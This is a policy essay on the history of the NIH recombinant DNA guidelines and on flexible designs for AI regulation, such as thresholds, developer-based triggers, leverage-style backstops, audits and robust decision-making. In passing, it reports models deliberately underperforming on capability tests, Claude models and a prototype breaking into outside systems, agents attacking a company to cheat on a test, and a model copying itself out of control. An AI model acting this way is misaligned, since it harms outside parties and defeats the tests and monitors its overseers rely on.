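In 1975 two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, had already reported separately that K-12 lasted only a few days in the guts of people who swallowed it. After decades in laboratories, the strain had lost much of what a gut bacterium needs. In June 1977 specialists in infection met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known, and they agreed that adding DNA could not make K-12 cause an epidemic. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, later admitted that such specialists should have been consulted from the start when the guidelines were written. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he judged that within six months of their publication the rules clearly needed revision.

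The most direct test of the cancer fear used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH, with Mark Israel and Hardy Chan, inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and put the plasmids into weakened K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected others, then tested the animals' blood for antibodies to the virus, which would reveal even a mild infection.

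None of the mice that received live bacteria became infected, and neither did any that received purified plasmids carrying one copy of the viral DNA. When the researchers cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid, it was infectious again, so the cloning had not ruined it. Polyoma DNA is normally a closed ring, and a single copy spliced into a plasmid is a broken ring that the mouse's cells can't easily repair. The researchers also tried bacterial viruses carrying two copies joined end to end, from which a cell can make a complete ring. Those infected mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself.

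The results appeared in March 1979. In a second study, live bacteria caused no tumours in newborn hamsters, but some of the purified recombinant DNA did. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* later that year that the experiments had not assessed all the risks. They had a point, since a gut bacterium that made a hormone or a toxin could harm someone without any virus being involved. Small experiments also can't rule out rare events. If all of 60 mice stay healthy, the true infection rate could still be about 5 per cent. But the result was strong evidence of safety for the particular fear being tested, because the mice received far more bacteria than a laboratory worker would be likely to swallow by accident, and the DNA came from a virus chosen for how easily it infects mice.

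In May 1977 a resident of Frederick, Maryland, asked a federal court to forbid the experiment, which NIH planned to do in a P4 laboratory there. The lawsuit threatened to block the main test of whether the supposed hazard existed. The court ruled for NIH the following March, partly because the agency had by then completed an environmental impact statement.

### How the rules loosened

| Date | Main changes |
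|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments exempt, less containment for others, and a set procedure for further revisions |
| January 1980 | Less containment for many experiments with K-12, and many researchers need to tell only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Less containment for work in other host cells, and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Work with K-12 and a few other hosts largely exempt |
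| April 1982 | Rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and advance review replaces outright bans |

*Source: Johnson and Fredrickson.*

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, estimated that about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the July 1981 change exempted most of the field. Cloning an ordinary human gene in K-12 required a P4 laboratory in 1976. By 1980 a P1 laboratory was usually enough, and in 1981 the experiment became exempt.

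The first revision took effect two months before the polyoma results were published. It rested mainly on what the specialists at Falmouth and later meetings had concluded about the bacteria, while the polyoma work supported the larger changes that followed. By then NIH also had several years of experience in which nobody had fallen ill from a recombinant organism, although this was weak evidence of safety because researchers were still taking so many precautions.

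The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had set up in October 1974, recommended each change to the rules, and the director of NIH made the final decision. Its early members were mostly scientists. At the end of 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, added 14 people, six of whom were not biologists.

The new committee did not approve everything scientists wanted. In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group disagreed, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, wrote an alternative that simplified the rules but kept them compulsory. The committee chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3.

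### Why NIH could change its mind

NIH could revise the guidelines without asking Congress because they were conditions attached to its grants. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Two got through committee, but none reached a vote in either chamber. A statute could have let an agency adjust the containment levels, but early versions of the bills included heavy penalties, and Congress would have had to pass another law to remove those.

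The 1976 guidelines promised frequent revision but set out no procedure for it, and Fredrickson admits that the rules were "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science moved on. Every change had to pass through hearings, environmental reviews and the health department's lawyers. Under the 1978 guidelines, NIH had to publish a proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee met, the committee discussed it in public, and the director decided. A standing committee with a regular agenda could then make several modest changes in quick succession, so no single revision had to settle the whole argument.

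Local committees helped as well. Each institution had an Institutional Biosafety Committee to review its experiments, so as the national rules relaxed, NIH could hand decisions to people who knew the laboratory instead of ending review altogether. The committees also sent information back to NIH. The K-12 exemption of 1981 began with a letter from their representatives, who had been reviewing these experiments for years.

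NIH restricted recombinant DNA work and also paid for research into its risks. Without that research, the agency would have known only that no accidents had occurred, and it could not have determined whether the bacteria were harmless or the precautions were working.

The guidelines had a serious gap because they did not bind companies that took no federal money. Most companies followed them anyway, and a few cities and states made them compulsory. A young industry that wanted to avoid legislation was more likely to comply voluntarily than one with more to lose would be.

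### The critics' case

Many critics complained that scientists were regulating themselves. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The organisers invited the rest, many of whom were doing the experiments in question or planning to. They settled disputed points by a show of hands. NIH then had to both promote and police the research.

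Fredrickson did open up the process. When the advisory committee finished its draft in December 1975, its chairman, Hans Stetten, telephoned him with the news and was crestfallen to learn that he wanted a public hearing. By then the scientists had left out the infection specialists and written rules that were too strict, an unlikely mistake for people protecting their own work. The critics' complaint fits 1981 better, when prominent researchers tried to remove the penalties. Outsiders on the committee may have helped to stop them, although Gottesman was also a scientist.

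Critics also object that the whole effort dealt with accidents rather than deliberate misuse. Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and in June 1982 the advisory committee declined to forbid the use of recombinant DNA to make them. It reasoned that a 1972 treaty, joined by both the United States and the Soviet Union, already covered such weapons. The Soviet Union was secretly breaking that treaty on a huge scale and using genetic engineering to make disease bacteria resist antibiotics. A ban in the NIH guidelines would not have stopped it. But the good safety record of recombinant DNA is very weak evidence about what somebody could do with it on purpose.

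The safety record is also poor evidence about which precautions mattered. Pollack and Cobb credit the debate with measures that let scientists use the technology safely. They may be right, but when a P3 laboratory using a weakened strain has no accident, the laboratory, the strain or neither may be the reason. Experience after 1981 is better evidence, because thousands of laboratories have cloned genes in K-12 with only ordinary care and no outbreak has followed. The elaborate containment of 1976 was therefore almost certainly unnecessary for that work. This experience can't show whether dangerous pathogens need containment, because researchers never stopped containing them.

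### The rules in 2026

The guidelines are still in force, and NIH has sometimes tightened them. In 2024 it added requirements for gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Since June 2025 institutions have had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees. In 2019 NIH stopped using the national advisory committee to review gene therapy trials, renamed it, and broadened its remit.

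NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes replacing the recombinant DNA rules entirely with a policy for all research with biohazards that may endanger human health. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH had planned to finish the policy that autumn, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Institutions would have six months to comply after the final version is published.

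The draft largely abandons the old test for which work the guidelines cover. The present guidelines apply only when someone has joined or synthesised DNA, so they exclude natural pathogens, even those far more dangerous than any altered K-12. The draft would add natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) and remove genetically modified plants. A table of changes from NIH (2026) shows that a single committee member could approve some low-risk work, including genetic changes to harmless microbes, so some experiments exempt since 1981 might need a light review again.

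The government deals separately with experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy restricting "dangerous gain-of-function" research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on what the research could lead to. NIH-funded projects that may involve dangerous gain-of-function research remain paused until the agency decides how to apply the policy.

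The draft keeps local committees, staff training, accident reporting and laboratories matched to the danger of the organism. Most of these duties make sense even if recombinant DNA poses no special hazard, because unmodified organisms can also be dangerous. In 1978, while NIH was relaxing its recombinant DNA rules, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox from an unmodified virus that almost certainly came from a laboratory in the same building.

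## Ways of writing rules that tolerate technical error

NIH could revise its recombinant DNA rules without asking Congress because no statute contained them. Keeping technical details out of statutes is one way to prepare for a mistaken technical claim. Lawmakers can also choose a trigger that changes more slowly than the technology, add a second measure in case the first fails, or ask for information that will be useful whichever theory turns out to be right. Governments have tried most of these methods, more often in other fields than in AI, and all of them have drawbacks.

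### Numbers that a regulator can change

A legislature can write the duties into a statute and let a regulator set the numerical threshold, as the European Union did for compute. California nearly fixed its threshold in the statute itself, as Winter and Bullock (2026) describe in *Radical Optionality*. The final version of SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months after Governor Newsom vetoed it, DeepSeek released R1, and the final training run for R1's base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Had the bill become law, California would have needed a new bill to lower the figure. Earlier versions had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think the fixed figure was meant to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them.

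The power to change a threshold doesn't help much if the law measures the wrong thing. The Commission can move the AI Act's threshold, but it can't make the Act regulate the companies that make models instead of the models themselves. Winter and Bullock report that developers are often unsure whether a modified model counts as a new one with duties of its own.

In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) write that legislators hesitate to let a regulator update which models a law covers. A change might surprise firms, and the regulator might stretch the law to cover things nobody intended or lack the expertise to choose well. They suggest a purpose clause to guard against overreach. For example, the law could let the regulator extend coverage only to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially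 raise a named risk. The regulator could then cover smaller models with dangerous abilities, but not ordinary chatbots.

Even when a law requires a review, someone still has to do it. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set a standard for lead in 1978 and first changed it in 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after a lawsuit had forced it to carry out a review. The deadline did little by itself, but it gave outsiders grounds to sue. In 2007, GAO examined nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of their rules since 2001. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. Agencies probably choose to review the rules they already suspect are wrong, so this doesn't prove that compulsory reviews are useless.

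An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule usually ends if they do nothing. But after the main American law on export controls lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force for 17 years by renewing a declaration of national emergency. An expiry date also helps a rule's opponents, who only have to block its renewal.

A formula can update a threshold without any review. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users, and the Commission must adjust that figure to keep it at a tenth of the EU's population. Population is easy to count, but a formula for training compute would need a forecast of algorithmic efficiency. If a law lowered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by a factor of three each year, it would be 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. That would be less than a third of the right figure if efficiency had only doubled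 each year (1.25 × 10^25), and more than four times the right figure if efficiency had grown fivefold each year (8 × 10^23).

### Triggers based on the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of large models. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. At the prices used earlier, $1 billion would pay for about seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The clause would cover a company like Anthropic no matter how little compute its individual models used.

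Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that the leading companies change much more slowly than their methods do. A law that covers a company doesn't have to settle whether a failed training run counts towards the total, or how much a model must change before it is new. The company could report any dangerous abilities it had found, both at regular intervals and before major decisions. The law could also deal with dangers that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. They are wary of making dangerous abilities the trigger for new duties, because a company would then have a reason not to look for them.

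A developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to avoid regulation, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that only a handful of firms would be worth watching. Accounting within one company may be harder to police. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could escape oversight if the rules for counting costs let them leave out spending on discarded versions of a model, or on anything outside the main training run.

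The trigger also misses small developers. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop today will cost about $110 million in two years and $37 million in three. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread this way and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special attention, because new dangers would tend to appear in their models first. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds combined with other measures, arguing that the risk comes from the models themselves and that the organisations building them vary a great deal.

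Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that regulating by company is common in finance. Its record there is mixed. In 2010 Congress set stricter standards for American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks just below it. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had urged Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold, had about $209 billion when it collapsed in March 2023. The government guaranteed all the bank's deposits because it feared a wider panic. Experts disagree about whether the older rules would have saved the bank, but its size was a poor guide to how much damage its failure could do.

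### Combining indicators

A rule can use two indicators and apply if either one gives a warning, or only if both do. Suppose each of two tests catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. If the tests' errors are independent, the results are:

- Caught if either test is enough: 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 per cent
- Caught if both must agree: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent
- False alarms if either is enough: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent
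- False alarms if both must agree: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

The table applies these rates to 1,000 new models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught (of 100) | Safe models flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 80 | 90 |
| Either of two independent tests | 96 | 171 |
| Both of two independent tests | 64 | 9 |
| Either or both, if the tests always agree | 80 | 90 |

If a warning only leads to a closer look, 171 false alarms may be worth accepting to catch 16 more dangerous models. A legislature might insist on both if the warning leads to a ban.

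As the last row shows, the second test adds nothing if both depend on the same claim, for instance that models don't hold back when tested. Partial overlap also makes the second test less useful. Suppose 10 of the 100 dangerous models hold back and pass both tests, and each test independently misses 10 of the other 90. Together the tests catch about 89, rather than the 96 they would catch if all their misses were independent. However many such tests the regulator adds, it will never catch more than 90.

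The final version of SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. Compute is most of the cost of training, and better algorithms reduce both. As chips got cheaper, the cost threshold would have excluded some models that exceeded the compute threshold, but it could not have brought in any model that used too little compute.

Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing compute thresholds with capability tests, which fail for different reasons. A compute threshold misses small, efficient models, while a capability test misses models that hide what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants to replace an old compute threshold with a capability-based definition of frontier models that is updated over time. That would tie the law more closely to the danger, but a regulator that used capability alone would lose the notice that compute gives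 before training starts. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) doubt that training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, measure of risk. If they are right that it is unnecessary, a rule that covers only models meeting both criteria would miss some dangerous ones, however good the capability test was.

A rule is easier to evade if it applies only when two technical criteria are both met. The American chip export limits of 2022 covered only chips that had both fast processors and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed only the links. If either feature had been enough to trigger the limits, Nvidia would have had to slow both.

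### The leverage ratio as a backstop

The best-known test of a crude rule against a sophisticated one comes from banking. Regulators require banks to fund some of their assets with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. Under the first international agreement, Basel I of 1988, the required amount depended on fixed risk weights for broad types of asset. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks calculate many of the weights with their own models. It relied on the technical claim that the models could measure how risky the assets were.

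Suppose the rule requires capital of 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and a bank holds £100 billion of mortgages. With Basel I's weight of 50 per cent, it needs £100 billion × 0.5 × 0.08, or £4 billion. If the bank's model puts the weight at 15 per cent, it needs only £1.2 billion, and losses of 1.2 per cent on the mortgages would use up that capital. A leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, without risk weights. At the international minimum of 3 per cent, the bank would need £3 billion whatever its model showed. In this example, the leverage ratio requires more capital than the risk-weighted rule whenever the average risk weight is below 37.5 per cent (3 divided by 8).

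Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, got its regulator's approval to use its own models in June 2007. It then raised its interim dividend by 30 per cent because it seemed to have capital to spare. In September its customers queued to withdraw their money. The direct cause was that the bank could no longer borrow, but thinner capital had made it riskier to lend to. Lehman Brothers reported a risk-weighted capital ratio of about 11 per cent, well above the minimum, five days before it went bankrupt in September 2008. Its shareholders' equity at the end of its 2007 financial year was $22.5 billion, only 3.3 per cent of its $691 billion of assets.

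*The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 paper by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, tested whether the leverage ratio or the risk-weighted ratio would have predicted which banks failed after 2006. The sample was about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of that year. The leverage ratio was a statistically significant predictor and the risk-weighted ratio was not. The Basel agreements had by then grown from 30 pages to 347 and then 616.

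Haldane and Madouros argued that a complicated model needs far more data than banks have. For example, an investment study by DeMiguel and colleagues (2009) estimated that a textbook method of choosing the best mix of 25 assets would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat putting an equal amount into each. With less data, the method bases the mix partly on chance patterns in past returns that don't last.

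Critics of the comparison note that most countries had no leverage limit before the crisis, so their banks had no reason to make the ratio look good, and it might predict less well once they did. The United States did have a limit, and Washington Mutual met it until the day it failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. A sample of 100 banks also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because they all went through the same crisis.

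A leverage limit can also encourage risk, because a bank needs as much capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan. In a 2017 paper for the European Central Bank, Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang found that banks bound by the new limit took slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it. In 2020 the Federal Reserve excluded government bonds and bank reserves from its limit for a year, because the limit was discouraging banks from holding the safest assets during the pandemic. American regulators eased the limit for the largest banks again in November 2025, so that it would be a backstop rather than the rule that usually determined how much capital they needed.

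In AI, a similar backstop could require any developer that spends more than a certain amount to secure its model weights and monitor its agents, even if its models had passed every capability test. Like the leverage ratio, it would be unfair to some careful companies. But it would still work if models learned to hide their abilities, which the tests can't detect. The duties would have to be cheap enough for a harmless company to bear, or regulators would face the same pressure to loosen them.

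### Duties that produce information

Rules that require developers to report what happened rely less on prediction than rules that classify models as dangerous in advance. In aviation, for example, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA does not enforce aviation rules, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation can often avoid a penalty. The system has collected more than two million reports, which reveal hazards nobody had thought to look for. The reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

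The AI Act's reporting duties depend partly on its compute threshold. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models without "systemic risk" have no duty to monitor them or report incidents after release. If a small model contributes to an accident, its provider, which knows the model best, may never have to report it. The researchers propose a shared reporting system with standard formats and protection for trade secrets. Their project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, and it also advises the EU to reconsider its compute thresholds, but the reporting gap exists regardless of who funded the research.

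Whistleblowers can reveal problems that a company hasn't reported. SB 53 protects only employees who work on critical safety risks. Winter and Bullock favour a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. They accept that broad protection could lead to some baseless lawsuits and help some employees take trade secrets with them.

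Outside auditors can check what companies report, and in 2026 they became part of American policy. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

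1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as use.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that checks them from outside.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to make sure their models don't break into other systems. Three of the six had recently disclosed incidents of this kind, including four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission.

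The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates that the companies accepted in December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

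The accord depends on fewer technical claims than most AI laws. It has no compute threshold, and its controls apply during training, so they should cover a prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face. But each company hires its own auditor and sets its own standards. An auditor can confirm that a company's monitors work as described without learning whether they would catch a dangerous model.

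An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who picks and pays the auditor matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. A chimney smoke reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model's safety, so AI auditors may find it even easier to report what their clients want.

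### Powers prepared in advance

Under the strategy Winter and Bullock call "radical optionality", governments would mostly avoid restricting AI for now but spend heavily on being able to regulate it well later. It includes reporting duties, government testing of models, better security at AI companies, and hiring more experts than current rules require. Some of these measures would be little work for developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

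In 2004, Congress let the FDA authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency. Congress didn't need to predict which disease would cause the emergency. The FDA used this power in December 2020 to authorise the first Covid-19 vaccines, a few weeks after the trial results came in. But in March 2020 it had used the same power to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, on weak evidence. It withdrew that authorisation in June, after a large trial found no benefit.

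Winter and Bullock address the objection that officials with a new power will find reasons to use it. They answer that most of their measures collect information or build expertise, which are harder to abuse than a power to shut companies down. They leave out broader emergency powers because they think the Pentagon has misused such powers in its dispute with Anthropic. This makes their plan safer but less complete, since a government might know early that a model was dangerous and still have no legal way to stop it.

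They also argue that almost any spending is justified if it has even a 5 per cent chance of helping with a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. That may justify a large budget, but it doesn't help a government choose between projects, since nearly every project would meet that standard. Governments are limited by expertise as well as money, and they struggle to hire AI experts partly because companies can pay them many times more.

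Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* proposes that governments and companies prepare their responses together. A public body would keep a list of scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger its response, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI. Mengesha warns that badly chosen triggers would either raise false alarms, creating pressure to relax the standards, or miss real problems, letting harm build up unnoticed.

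### Robust decision-making

Planners usually choose the best policy for a forecast, but robust decision-making is designed for cases where people can't agree on the forecast. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in hundreds of different futures and look for what the bad results have in common. They then change the policy and rerun the simulations, looking for a version that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

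In a well-known study published in 2010, Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND tested a 25-year plan by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water east of Los Angeles. The plan made no allowance for climate change. They tested it in 200 futures with different weather, demand, costs and supplies of imported water, and it proved far too expensive in more than half of them. Most of the bad futures combined drier weather, less imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. Plans did much better if the agency took some cheap measures at once, such as saving water, then checked its supplies every few years and added more only if they were running short. Managers could support such a plan even if they disagreed about how dry the future would be.

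Mengesha recommends this approach for AI companies' safety policies but doesn't work through an example. A crude comparison of AI triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | Progress comes from larger runs | Large firms train more efficiently | Small firms catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Covers the leading models | Misses many of them | Misses most |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Covers them | Covers them | Misses most |
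| Either of these, or a dangerous result in a government test | Covers them | Covers them | Covers those it tests |

The last trigger does best in every column, but only because the table leaves out its drawbacks. A government would need enough testers to examine small firms' models, and the developers of many harmless models would face extra duties. A proper analysis would estimate both burdens.

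The method is less reliable for AI than for water. Engineers understand how rain fills a reservoir well enough to simulate it, but nobody has an equally good model of how AI develops. The analysts also choose which futures to consider, and they may leave out the one that turns out to matter. In 2023, few people would have included a future in which hundreds of AI agents attacked another company to cheat on a test.

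### The case against flexibility

Critics object that all these devices make a rule easier to change or harder to predict. Once a regulator can move a threshold, companies have a permanent reason to lobby over it. In 2002 the United States more than doubled its limit on computer exports, partly because of a mistaken industry forecast. The Delaney Clause, by contrast, was hard to weaken quietly because it left the FDA so little discretion.

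Flexibility also makes a commitment less believable. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a classic example in 1977. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway and the government pays for the dams. An AI company might train a model that it can't yet make safe if it expects the regulator to relax the rule once the money is spent. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years.

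Uncertainty also hurts firms that want to comply. A developer may plan its data centres years ahead, and it can't budget for safety work if the threshold might change next month. Arnold and Bernardo would limit this uncertainty with fixed review dates, a set procedure and advance notice. A law could also limit how much the regulator may change the threshold at one time.

These objections are stronger against rules that let a duty change than against rules that let only a number change. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it changed the duty itself, and the decision was made by the people a pause would have hurt. A statute could let a regulator update the threshold for safety testing but require a vote of the legislature to abolish the tests. Companies would still lobby over the threshold, but they would have less to gain than if the regulator could abolish the tests.

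Leicht's *A Moving Target* raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone knows enough to write broad AI rules. Writing just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, Leicht argues that lawmakers keep aiming at the technical methods of the day, which developers then abandon. EU lawmakers first aimed the AI Act at finished AI systems, then added compute thresholds when general-purpose models arrived. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer before answering.

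Leicht supports transparency duties, which work whatever technical method is used, but considers them too small for the problem. He also expects poor results from rules that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of capability. If the condition is vague, such as a panel's judgement, firms can't plan. If it is a precise test, a developer can make its model underperform on purpose to avoid the rule. Politicians also get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years. He concludes that lawmakers should take the smaller steps now and delay comprehensive regulation until somebody can recognise a lasting technical approach or design better conditional rules.

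Measurement has proved about as hard as Leicht feared. In 2026 neither Anthropic nor METR could say with confidence whether AI research had doubled in speed. But if policymakers wait for a lasting approach, they face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology may be too entrenched to control by the time it is well understood. Leicht's own mid-2025 sketch of AI's direction had developers relying more on reinforcement learning and long reasoning and less on pretraining, but within a year OpenAI's pretraining was improving several times faster than before.
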